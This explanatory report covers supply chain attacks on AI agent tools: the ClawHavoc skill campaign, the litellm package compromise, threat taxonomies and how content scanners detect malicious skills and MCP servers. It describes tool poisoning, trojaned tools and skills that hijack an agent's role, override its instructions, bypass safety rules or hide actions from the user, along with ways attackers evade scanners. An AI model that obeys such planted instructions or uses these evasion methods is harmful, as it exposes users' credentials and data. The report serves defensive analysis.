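# Detecting supply chain attacks on AI agent tools: content scanning and behavioural detection

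## What is a supply chain attack on an AI agent's tools?

In a software supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with a program, or with a component it depends on, somewhere between its author and its users. People who choose to install the program then install the attacker's changes with it. Attackers have done this for years through public code registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In early 2026, they began targeting AI agents' tools on a large scale.

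An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. A model alone produces only text. As Granados explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), its user then has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email that the model has suggested. An agent takes such steps itself, using tools. A tool is any program, plugin or skill that an agent can call or follow to do part of its task. The agent program passes the model's request to the tool, the tool runs and returns a result, and the model uses that result to decide the next step.

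Agents are attractive targets because of the data they can access. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists a memory of earlier tasks, a store of documents and the user's credentials, which are the passwords and access keys the agent uses to log in to other services. These are often ordinary files on the user's computer, and the credentials are commonly in a single settings file. A tool that runs on the same computer inherits the agent's access to all of them.

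### How a tool reaches an agent

Developers commonly publish tools in two formats. One is the MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading the standard's main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The other format is the skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents that contains a main instruction file, a second file on filling in forms, and a script that extracts a form's fields.

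The author uploads the tool to a registry or marketplace. These have grown very large. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts one of them, SkillsMP, at over 1.6 million skills. Few registries or marketplaces closely check what they list. The official MCP Registry verifies that a publisher owns the account or web domain used in the tool's name, but it leaves code scanning to upstream package collections and downstream marketplaces. Its *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

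Installing a skill mostly means copying its folder. For an MCP server that runs on the user's own machine, a launcher program downloads the server and the packages it depends on, then starts it with the user's privileges. Other MCP servers run on their operator's machines, and the user only sets up a connection to them.

Next, the tool has to appear in the model's context, the text the model works from at a given moment. The agent program requests a list of tools from an MCP server and adds their names and descriptions to the context. Skills load in stages. At startup, only each skill's name and description enter the context. The agent loads the full instructions when a task seems to require them, and opens further files or runs scripts as needed. Anthropic points out that the agent can run a script without loading it into the context, which saves space. This also means the model may run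 code that was never in its context.

The user rarely chooses the tool for a given step. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them as the task seems to require, but it recommends that a human be able to refuse any call. A tool normally receives only the inputs the model passes to it, such as a search term, not the whole conversation. The tool's output is then added to the model's context.

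A tool can also change after someone approves it. When its author publishes a new version, a launcher may fetch it at the next start. The operator of a remote server can also change the server's code with no visible sign to the user.

### Where an attacker can enter

The simplest attack is to publish a new tool that is malicious from the start. According to Hu and colleagues, this attack succeeds only if users install the tool, the model then selects it, and its code does the harm. An attractive name and description help meet the first two conditions, because people and models choose tools largely by the same text.

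Attackers clone popular tools because people already want them. They give the copy a similar name or present it as an improvement, and add malicious content. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) cites a count by the firm AIR Security of 487 public code repositories that still carried malicious files from one such campaign in late November 2026. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers and had been modified by the attacker using a stolen access token. Attackers can also publish a clean clone and add malicious code later, as they did with a family of copied skills described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

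An attacker who steals a maintainer's account needs no disguise, because existing users already trust the source. Attackers can also compromise a dependency, so that the tool's own code is unaltered but a package it relies on is malicious. An attack on litellm, a Python package for working with language models, involved both methods on 24 March 2026. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers used a compromised maintainer account. FutureSearch (2026) found no matching version in the project's public code; someone had apparently uploaded the malicious version directly to PyPI.

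FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how the package reached the company through an MCP server. One of its developers was working in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, when Cursor started the company's own MCP server, which was mostly disused. The server relied on litellm but did not specify a version, so the launcher fetched the latest, which the attackers had uploaded minutes before. The attack was discovered only because a mistake in the malware made it keep launching new copies of itself until the machine froze. FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. The attack did not involve deceiving a model, and a review of the MCP server's own code would have found no problem more serious than the missing version number.

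Finally, a tool may fetch content from the internet each time it runs, and whoever controls that content controls part of the tool. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a demonstration by AIR Security in which the skill contained no malicious code but pointed agents to a page that its author could rewrite. A skill called money-radar, which presented itself as an adviser on financial products, did something similar for profit. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that on every use the skill made the agent download a list of about 60 products, with instructions to always recommend the links in it. The links earned the skill's publisher commissions, and the publisher could change what agents recommended by editing the list, without changing the skill itself.

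### Harm in the text, in the code, or in both

A hypothetical weather tool has the description "returns the forecast for a city". Its code sends the city's name to a weather service and returns the temperature. An attacker can corrupt this tool in three different ways.

In the first version, the attacker leaves the code alone and adds a sentence to the description, claiming that accurate forecasts require the user's saved passwords and instructing the model to look them up and include them with the city name. The code then forwards its input as usual, this time to a service that the attacker runs. This is tool poisoning, an attack that puts commands to the model in a tool's description, instructions or output. It works only if the model reads and obeys the added sentence.

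In the second version, the description stays unchanged. The code returns the correct forecast, but it also reads the file of passwords and sends a copy to the attacker. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a trojaned tool precisely. Let t₀ be the original tool and t the altered one. They have the same interface, I(t) = I(t₀), and return the same output for every input x, O(t, x) = O(t₀, x), but running t also has a covert harmful effect. The model's context is the same with either tool, so a more careful model would not protect against the attack.

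A real attack closely resembles this second version. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes rankaj, a skill on the ClawHub marketplace that posed as a weather assistant. The skill fetched real data from an open weather service, but it also sent the agent's settings file, which contained keys to paid AI services, to an outside address.

The third version splits the attack between the written instructions and a script in the same folder. The instructions tell the agent to download a file of regional settings before the first forecast, and the script loads those settings and carries out whatever they specify. Plenty of legitimate software does either of these things, but harm results when the downloaded file contains commands and the agent performs both steps in order. Guo and colleagues call this a mixed attack and observe that "neither side needs to appear fully malicious alone".

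A reviewer who reads only descriptions can catch the first version but will miss the second, and the reverse is true for a reviewer who reads only code. To catch the third, a reviewer must read both and work out what an agent would do with them together.

### ClawHavoc

The best-documented real case began in late January 2026 on ClawHub, where people publish skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on users' own computers. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026). Users typically let it run commands, read and write files, and hold the credentials for their other accounts. Antiy CERT found that a person needed only a GitHub account at least one week old to publish a skill on ClawHub.

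The attackers planted mostly documentation. A typical skill, presented as a way to track a cryptocurrency wallet or summarise YouTube videos, came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking text. Under the heading "Prerequisites", the attackers wrote that the skill would not work without a helper program. On Windows, this was a program that recorded keystrokes, hidden in a password-protected archive that automated scanners could not inspect. Mac users were told to paste a command into the terminal, which installed a program that steals data. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) identified this program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Trend Micro, it collects credentials, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and files from common folders. The group OpenSourceMalware thought the program was probably a new strain of NovaStealer instead.

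Users found these skills by searching the marketplace. The attackers uploaded dozens of near-identical copies under slightly different names, mostly on topics that attract people with cryptocurrency, and registered 29 skills under variants and misspellings of ClawHub's name. One account's skills were downloaded almost 7,000 times, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). Downloading a skill did not by itself infect a machine, because a user or agent still had to follow the false prerequisite.

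Sources differ on whether ClawHavoc tricked users or their agents. Koi and Antiy CERT say it tricked people into copying the command themselves. Guo and colleagues say the same section of text tricked the agent, which followed it as legitimate guidance. Both accounts can be right, depending on how much a given user lets the agent do. ClawHavoc was large-scale tool poisoning if it tricked the agent, but closer to a phishing email placed inside a skill if it tricked the user.

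Two groups found the campaign independently. The OpenSourceMalware team, which had hunted for malware in npm and PyPI, looked through ClawHub and found the first malicious skill within minutes. Many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the opening paragraph. At the security company Koi, researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent named Alex to audit every skill then on the marketplace, and checked each finding himself. (Koi published the account in the agent's voice.) The first wave was not very cleverly hidden, and OpenSourceMalware saw no evidence that anyone was scanning ClawHub's skills.

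The published counts differ a good deal, and they measure different things:

- Koi, whose findings came out on 1 February 2026, counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and attributed 335 of them to the one campaign. An update of 16 February raised the total to 824, by which time the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.
- OpenSourceMalware, in a post last updated on 3 February, counted 386 for the large wave that began on 31 January, after 28 in a smaller wave from 27 to 29 January.
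- Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts as of 5 February.
- Unit 42, in June 2026, wrote of "over 300 skills" that shared the false-prerequisite pattern in the original disclosure, which fits Koi's 335.

Koi's count of 824 is lower than Antiy CERT's 1,184 even though it was made later, so growth over time cannot explain the gap. Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's whole historical repository, including skills the marketplace had already removed, and counted malicious packages of every kind. Its total is therefore a fair measure of how many malicious packages had ever appeared on ClawHub by that date, but a poor guide to how many a visitor would have encountered on a given day. Guo and colleagues cite it as the size of a single coordinated campaign, which goes a little beyond what Antiy CERT counted, though two accounts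 did upload about nine tenths of the packages.

ClawHub removed most of the skills and then introduced automated scanning. On 17 May 2026, an account published two new skills with the same kind of false prerequisite the campaign had used and a new server behind it. Unit 42 found that ClawHub's automated audit had passed one skill and returned no verdict on the other.

### Four measures of a detector's accuracy

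There are two main types of detector for malicious tools. A content scanner reads a tool's description, instructions or code without running it. A behavioural monitor checks what a tool does when it runs, such as its network traffic or file access. The same four measures apply to both. Suppose a detector examines 100 tools, of which 10 are malicious, close to the share that Koi found on ClawHub in its first audit.

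| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign tools | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of malicious tools that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign tools that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are malicious, here 8 of 17, or about 47%, so more than half of this detector's alarms are false. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign tools that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, here 90%, which gives (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

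Balanced accuracy, the last measure, is useful because most of these tools are safe. A detector that passed all 100 without checking them would be correct on 90, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Of the four measures, only precision depends on how common malicious tools are. If the same detector checks 1,000 tools, 10 of them malicious, it still catches 8 but flags 99 benign tools, so its precision falls from 47% to about 7%.

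## How do these attacks map onto established threat taxonomies?

A threat taxonomy is a catalogue of attack methods with fixed names and definitions. Security teams use them to compare incidents that different companies describe differently, and to check which kinds of attack a product addresses. The main ones for AI agents' tools are ATT&CK and ATLAS, both from the US research organisation MITRE, and several lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

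### What each catalogue classifies

ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". Its main units are tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as stealing credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026 and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

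In ATT&CK, tampering with software on its way to users is Supply Chain Compromise (T1195). Sub-technique T1195.001 covers dependencies and development tools, which fits the litellm attack, and T1195.002 covers finished applications. A skill that is malicious from its first upload fits T1195 less well, because the attacker wrote it instead of tampering with someone else's product.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a particular model). ATLAS also includes techniques that no attacker is known to have used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence: "feasible" for a technique that works in research, "demonstrated" for one that works in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" for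 one that an attacker has used in a real incident.

Five ATLAS entries concern malicious tools or the data that tools retrieve. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, reproduces them:

- *AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0010.005) is the entry for supply chain compromise. The attacker uses an agent's tools as a way into the victim's AI supply chain.
- *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104) covers creating a malicious tool and placing it in a code repository, package registry or skill marketplace, or offering it as a remote server.
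- *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0011.002) covers the moment when a victim invokes such a tool through an agent.
- *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) covers altering a benign tool that the agent already uses, in order to keep a lasting influence over it.
- *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers planting malicious content on the victim's system for a tool to retrieve.

One attack can fall under several taxonomy entries. A ClawHavoc skill belongs under AML.T0104 when the attacker uploads it and under AML.T0011.002 when an agent uses it. The money-radar skill is harder to place because its publisher needed to edit only a remotely hosted list, not the installed skill or anything else on the victim's system.

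OWASP's lists are shorter and rank broad risks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites goal hijacking (ASI01) and supply chain compromise (ASI04) as top risks in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. The 2025 edition of OWASP's separate list for MCP includes tool poisoning (MCP03) and supply chain attacks (MCP04). OWASP has a third list for agent skills.

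These catalogues define "tool poisoning" differently. The ATLAS entry includes hidden logic, so it covers trojaned tools. OWASP's definition, as Yuan and colleagues paraphrase it, covers only hidden instructions in a tool's responses, which excludes trojaned tools. When a vendor says its product "covers tool poisoning", a buyer therefore needs to ask which definition the vendor means.

### Fourteen patterns in 98,380 skills

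Liu and colleagues adapted ATT&CK to skills, then searched real skills for suspicious patterns. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills hosted on GitHub. Two of the researchers defined 14 suspicious patterns after inspecting known attacks and a pilot sample of 200 skills. They grouped the patterns into six ATT&CK phases.

| Phase | Patterns | Share of the 157 confirmed malicious skills |
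|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | File system enumeration; network reconnaissance | 7.6% |
| Credential access | Credential harvesting; credential file access | 68.2% |
| Execution | Command injection; remote script execution | 75.2% |
| Defence evasion | Obfuscated code; hidden instructions | 15.9% |
| Exfiltration | External data transmission; data exfiltration via code execution | 57.3% |
| Impact | Instruction override; behaviour manipulation; excessive permissions; privilege escalation | 69.4% |

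To find malicious skills, the researchers first scanned every skill with fixed text-matching rules and had a language model, GPT-5.2, look for malicious instructions. This produced 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

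That is 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 630. Koi's first audit of ClawHub, which took place during a campaign, found 12%. At a rate of 0.16%, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of just over 1%.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound, and the true number could be far higher. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If the same share of all 4,130 were malicious, the collection would contain about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4%. But a trigger that never fired is weak evidence of harm, and most of the skills that behaved suspiciously without being confirmed turned out to be benign. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern went largely unexamined.

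The researchers labelled 632 instances of the patterns across the 157 skills. Remote script execution was the most common, with 159 instances, followed by behaviour manipulation with 119 and credential harvesting with 112. About 84% of all instances were in the skill's main instruction file, and only 8.5% were in code files. The only one of the 14 patterns that did not appear was network reconnaissance (looking for other machines to attack). Liu and colleagues suggest that it is of little use to a skill that already runs with the user's access.

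These proportions depend heavily on one publisher, who uploaded 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each impersonating a different brand. Of those 85, 83 combined credential harvesting with remote script execution, compared with only 5 of the other 72. Liu and colleagues also distinguish "data thieves", which fetch and run remote scripts, from "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions. They count 110 data thieves, 16 agent hijackers and 8 skills that do both. At least 75 of the 110 data thieves came from the same publisher, so this split also partly reflects one attacker's habits.

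The six phases also differ from ATT&CK's own tactics. Liu and colleagues list privilege escalation under Impact, whereas ATT&CK has a separate tactic for it. MITRE later split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in its April release (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic in version 2026.07. Anyone comparing two mappings needs to know which version each one used.

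### Twenty-nine attacks that leave network evidence

Yuan and colleagues also started from ATT&CK, but they wanted attacks that a monitor could recognise from network traffic. They needed these for MCPTrojanBench, a test set in which they added malicious code to 139 real MCP servers. They chose the attacks in four steps:

1. They took the techniques that ATT&CK links to three kinds of network data: new connections, the content of traffic, and the flow of traffic.
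2. They kept techniques that apply to Linux or to network devices, and dropped any general technique that has sub-techniques.
3. A language model judged whether each remaining technique could be simulated realistically in a container, and wrote a specification for it.
4. They generated a script for each technique and ran it while recording the traffic. A technique stayed in if its script ran successfully and left a verifiable pattern in the recording.

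The first step removes every attack whose effects stay on the machine, such as deleting or encrypting the user's files. A tool that reads a password file can appear in the benchmark only if it later sends the contents off the machine. The second step removes attacks specific to Windows and macOS, the two systems ClawHavoc's malware targeted. Yuan and colleagues also leave out remote MCP servers, whose harmful traffic may not pass through the user's machine, and code that acts only after a delay or when a condition is met.

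The result was 29 attacks, including several ways of smuggling data out, several ways of disguising an attacker's commands as ordinary traffic, and phishing messages sent from inside an organisation. They correspond to only 25 separate ATT&CK entries, because five are versions of one technique, Remote System Discovery, using different network protocols. The list also includes both Traffic Signaling and its sub-technique, Port Knocking, although the second step should have removed Traffic Signaling.

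Those five discovery attacks, about a sixth of the attack types in the benchmark, are a form of network reconnaissance, the only pattern that Liu and colleagues found in none of their 157 confirmed malicious skills. The two studies examined different kinds of tool, so network reconnaissance may be more common in real MCP servers. Yuan and colleagues selected attacks for their visibility in traffic, not for how often attackers use them.

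### One credential theft, step by step

Flow Nexus, one of the 157 skills, shows how the evidence for a single attack is spread out. It offered to automate workflows, but it also searched the folders where developers keep login keys, collected credentials from environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts, often including access keys), and sent the credentials to an address disguised as an analytics service.

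The table below assumes that a script in the skill's folder does the stealing. System calls are requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or make a connection.

| Step | Closest entry | Text | Code | System calls | Network traffic | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads the skill | ATLAS AML.T0104 | No | No | No | No | No |
| The skill requests more permissions than its task needs | Excessive permissions | Yes, in its settings | No | No | No | No |
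| The instructions steer the agent towards unsafe behaviour | Behaviour manipulation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if it complies |
| The agent runs the script | ATLAS AML.T0011.002 | Yes, if the instructions call for it | No | Yes, a new process | No | Yes |
| The script searches the key folders | File system enumeration | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The script reads the environment variables | Credential harvesting | No | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
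| The script sends the credentials away | External data transmission | No | Yes | Yes, a connection | Yes | No |

Uploading leaves evidence only in the marketplace's records, such as the age of the account. Reading environment variables is almost invisible at run time because the values are already in the program's memory and can be read without a request to the operating system. The theft produces network traffic only in its last step, and the destination may look ordinary. Only a monitor that can decrypt the traffic can read its contents. A person watching the agent would see it run one script and receive a normal result.

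The evidence is in different places if the skill's instructions tell the agent to do the stealing itself. The commands then appear in the skill's text and in the record of the agent's actions, while the code files may contain nothing harmful. The system calls come from the agent's own processes.

Even assigning the labels involves judgement. Liu and colleagues label Flow Nexus as credential harvesting, external transmission, behaviour manipulation and excessive permissions. They do not label it as file system enumeration, although their description mentions the folder search.

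### Attacks on the agent's goals, identity and instructions

Many attacks that are specific to agents still fit old categories. Liu and colleagues describe a skill that redirected every request meant for the Claude model through a server the attacker controlled, a technique ATT&CK has long listed as Adversary-in-the-Middle. Guo and colleagues describe a skill, project-init, that changed the agent's settings so that each new session fetched and ran the attacker's code. This is persistence, a standard ATT&CK tactic, although the code runs when an agent session starts instead of when the computer starts.

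Other attacks change what the agent is trying to do. Guo and colleagues found two skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, that recast the agent as a "sovereign" being. A script changed the agent's stated purpose to serving a named person, collecting other agents' instructions and spreading the same project to them. A third skill, autonomous-mobile-builder, put a mandatory policy above its ordinary instructions. The policy forbade the agent to explain what it was doing and allowed it only to run the listed commands.

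ATT&CK's tactics have no natural place for instructions that manipulate an AI agent. An entry on invisible characters, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, mentions instructions to AI systems hidden in emails and documents, but only as an example of concealment. Liu and colleagues put instruction override and behaviour manipulation under Impact, alongside excessive permissions. ATLAS and OWASP fit these attacks better. The 2025 update to ATLAS added entries for poisoning an agent's context and modifying its configuration, and OWASP lists goal hijacking as a risk.

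For MalSkillBench, their collection of malicious skills, Guo and colleagues therefore used 15 behaviours in two groups. Nine come from earlier work on malicious software packages: data exfiltration, credential theft, remote code execution, malware delivery, persistence, reverse shell (which gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine), ransomware, resource abuse and privilege escalation. The other six concern control of the agent:

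- Role hijack replaces the agent's identity with another.
- Safety bypass tells the agent to ignore its safety rules.
- Instruction override tells it to disregard earlier instructions.
- System prompt leak makes it reveal the instructions its developer gave it.
- Goal hijacking covertly redirects its task.
- Content manipulation puts biased or false material into its output.

Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 12 (1.7%) belong to this second group. Five are cases of goal hijacking, three of instruction override, two of role hijack, one of safety bypass and one of content manipulation. None is a system prompt leak.

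The share appears much larger in Liu and colleagues' data, where 24 of 157 skills (15%) contained an instruction override. The gap is partly due to how the two studies counted. Guo and colleagues labelled each skill with a single behaviour, so a skill that overrides instructions to install malware may count only as malware delivery. Liu and colleagues recorded every pattern they found, about four per skill. The two studies also used different sources, and most of Guo and colleagues' real samples came from two accounts on ClawHub.

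Attacks of this second kind are also harder to confirm. When Guo and colleagues tested further malicious skills they had generated, those with harmful code left a median of seven matching pieces of evidence in files, processes or network connections. For attacks made purely of instructions, the researchers relied on an LLM judge, a language model that read the agent's output and decided whether its behaviour had changed. Some of these attacks do leave evidence on the system, since an agent that obeys an instruction to open a password file opens it. But an agent that gives biased advice may leave no evidence except the advice itself. Another of Liu and colleagues' skills told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient on emails to several people, without telling the user. The only trace outside the skill's text would be an extra address on an email the user had asked for.

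### Why coverage of a taxonomy is not a detection rate

Vendors and researchers often describe a detector by the number of taxonomy entries it covers. That number reflects which attacks the designers considered, but it doesn't measure how many malicious tools the detector would catch.

A single taxonomy entry can include many different attacks. Remote System Discovery covers five attacks in MCPTrojanBench, and a developer whose detector recognises only one of them could still claim to cover the entry. Finding out what a detector catches requires building the attacks and running them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has begun to do this for AI systems, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

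Coverage also doesn't measure false alarms. Liu and colleagues' 14 patterns matched 27 candidates for every skill they confirmed as malicious, because ordinary software also reads access keys and sends data to outside servers. Finding 13 of the 14 patterns among the 157 confirmed skills also doesn't show that the list is complete. A skill had to match at least one pattern to become a candidate, so the study would have missed any attack that matched none of them.

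Attackers also use some entries far more often than others. In Guo and colleagues' real samples, 609 of the 703 skills delivered malware. A detector that caught only those skills would cover one of the 15 behaviours but have 87% recall on the real samples, while one that caught the other 14 behaviours and missed malware delivery would have 13% recall.

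## How does a content scanner decide that a tool is malicious?

Content scanners use six main methods, and most products combine several of them. The simplest method compares a file with a list of known malware. Others search for suspicious text, analyse the structure of the code, trace how data moves through it, or compare the permissions a tool declares with those it uses. The sixth method, which requires the most interpretation, uses an LLM judge to read the tool and assess whether its behaviour fits its purpose.

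The earlier weather tool with hidden code, repackaged as a forecast skill, shows how their results differ. Its instruction file lists network access as a requirement and contains an instruction for the agent to run a short Python script. The script fetches the forecast, but it also sends the agent's settings file, which holds the user's access keys, to a second address in what looks like a usage report. The skill is new, so no security company has seen it.

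### Known files

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. The scanner computes a hash for each file in the tool and flags any file whose hash is on a list of known malware. Cisco's *FAQ* for its skill scanner describes an optional check that looks up the hashes of binary files, such as compiled programs, in VirusTotal. This Google service collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines.

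Exact hash matching rarely raises false alarms, because a match means that someone has already judged the same file to be malicious. But it often misses malicious files, because any new or altered file passes. Malware signatures describe byte sequences typical of a malware family, so they can also match altered copies. Some products still rely on exact matches for their strictest action. For example, VirusTotal (2026) offers an agent integration that can block a file outright, but only if VirusTotal has already flagged its exact hash.

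The forecast skill passes because nobody has catalogued its script. A scanner can also miss known malware that isn't in the folder it scans. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a ClawHub skill called "Yahoo Finance", which no antivirus engine flagged. The package contained almost no code, only instructions to download and run a program from elsewhere. When VirusTotal fetched the macOS version of that program, 16 engines identified it as malicious.

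### Suspicious text

Pattern scanners search a tool's instructions and code for text that often appears in attacks. The patterns are usually regular expressions, each of which can match many different strings, such as any web address followed by a file path. YARA is a rule format that combines several text or byte patterns with a condition, for example that at least two must appear in the same file.

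A match suggests that a tool is malicious but doesn't prove it, so scanners give each rule a severity. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source skill scanner with 64 patterns, adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. It labels a skill "safe" up to 20 points, advises caution up to 50, and recommends against installing it above that.

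Sending data to an outside address counts as a medium finding. If that were the only match, the forecast skill would score 13 and pass as safe. A legitimate weather skill would get the same score, because it also has to contact an outside service. A rule that flags credential reads would separate the two, but only if it covered this settings file.

Snyk found both missed threats and false alarms in one test of a pattern scanner called skill-defender. The scanner reported nothing in a fake skill that Snyk had built to steal data, because the code matched none of the strings on the scanner's list. It then reported 20 problems in its own files, which contained that list.

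Attackers can also disguise text so that a rule no longer matches it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a text-cleaning skill with invisible characters scattered through an instruction to send away access keys. A person would read the sentence normally, but a search for its key phrases would fail. Scanners can fix this problem by removing invisible characters before searching, as VirusTotal recommends.

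### Code structure

A syntax tree represents a program as a hierarchy of functions, calls and values. Rules that work on the tree can distinguish a call to a dangerous function from a comment that mentions it, and spacing and layout don't affect them.

SkillSpector's eight rules of this kind look for code that runs text as a program, starts other programs, or loads modules whose names it works out as it runs. SkillSpector rates two findings as critical: a direct call to Python's exec function, which runs text as a program, and a script that executes text it has downloaded or decoded.

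The forecast skill triggers none of the eight rules, because it only opens a file and makes a network request. Syntax-tree rules generally miss attacks built from such common operations. They also raise false alarms on legitimate tools that need more powerful operations. For example, a skill that runs a developer's tests has to start another program, which SkillSpector treats as a high-severity finding. That adds 32.5 points to the skill's score, enough for a warning.

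### The path from a secret to the network

Data-flow analysis is taint tracking done without running the code. The scanner marks certain inputs, such as credentials and file contents, as sensitive sources, and certain operations, such as network requests, as sinks. It then follows each value from a source through the program's variables and functions to see whether it reaches a sink.

In the forecast skill, the script reads the settings file into a variable, copies that variable into the usage report, and passes the report to a network request. SkillSpector has a high-severity rule for this path from file contents to the network. That finding alone would raise the skill's score from 13 to 45.5 and change the recommendation from "safe" to "caution". A legitimate weather script would not trigger this rule, because it sends only the name of a city.

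This method typically raises false alarms on tools that use paid services. Many honest tools do, and they have to send the user's access key to the service to log in. SkillSpector classes such a flow from a credential to the network as critical. If that rule fired, it would by itself give the tool 65 points and a recommendation not to install. To avoid such errors, a scanner has to judge whether the destination is the service that issued the key.

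A scanner can miss an attack when the data's path leaves the code it can analyse. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* follows data through Python files and shell commands, but checks scripts in other languages with text patterns instead. The Python analysis, which is the check best suited to the forecast skill, is also off by default. The default settings run the text patterns, a check of compiled Python files and the analysis of shell commands.

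Natural-language instructions are a larger gap. If the skill's author deleted the harmful lines from the script and told the agent to send the settings file instead, the code would contain no path for the scanner to find. VirusTotal reports that it judged 6,637 of the 35,878 skills submitted to it malicious, and that 62% of those contained no malicious code. That share depends on how VirusTotal labels skills, but it is too large to treat such skills as rare exceptions.

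### Declared and actual permissions

Some scanners infer from the code which permissions a tool needs and compare them with those its author declared. The forecast skill declares network access but also reads files. SkillSpector treats an undeclared ability as a high-severity finding, which would bring the skill's score to 78 and the recommendation to "do not install".

The attacker could avoid this finding by declaring file access too. A weather skill has no obvious need to access files, but the comparison only checks whether the declaration is complete. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises developers who get this finding to either remove the behaviour or update the permissions. Both remedies are reasonable for an honest author, but a dishonest one could also update the permissions and keep the behaviour.

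False alarms arise when honest authors forget to list a permission or declare none. Missing declarations are common because OpenClaw's marketplace doesn't require authors to declare what a skill can access, and MCP servers describe their tools' inputs and outputs but not the resources they use (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*). SkillSpector reports a missing declaration as a medium-severity finding if it detects abilities in the code.

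### SkillFortify's guarantee

Bhardwaj's own scanner, SkillFortify, is designed to turn the comparison of permissions into a proof. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique engineers have used to show that aircraft software is free of certain errors. The analysis computes a simplified description that covers every possible run of a program, rather than testing the program on particular inputs. No method can predict the exact behaviour of every program, so the analysis is designed to overestimate a program's access rather than underestimate it.

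SkillFortify ranks access as NONE, READ, WRITE or ADMIN. For a single resource, such as the user's files, let C be the highest level that the skill could reach in any real run, A the level that the analysis computes, and D the level that the author declared. The analysis is sound, which means that C ≤ A always holds. SkillFortify passes the skill only if A ≤ D. A skill that passes therefore has C ≤ D, so it cannot exceed its declared access.

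For the forecast skill, D is NONE for files and A is at least READ, so SkillFortify would not certify it. If the author declared READ, the skill could pass and still contain the leak, because the proof covers access beyond the declaration but not misuse of declared access.

The proof covers only the kinds of behaviour that the mathematical model represents, which Bhardwaj calls "the modelled domain". A second proof, that a running skill cannot gain extra authority, assumes that code can reach a resource only through permissions it has explicitly received. Bhardwaj also assumes a perfect sandbox, much as proofs about secure communication often assume unbreakable encryption. Current agents fall far short of these conditions. OpenClaw runs skills with the agent's full privileges, and Bhardwaj found that none of the three ecosystems he surveyed formally limits a skill to what it declares.

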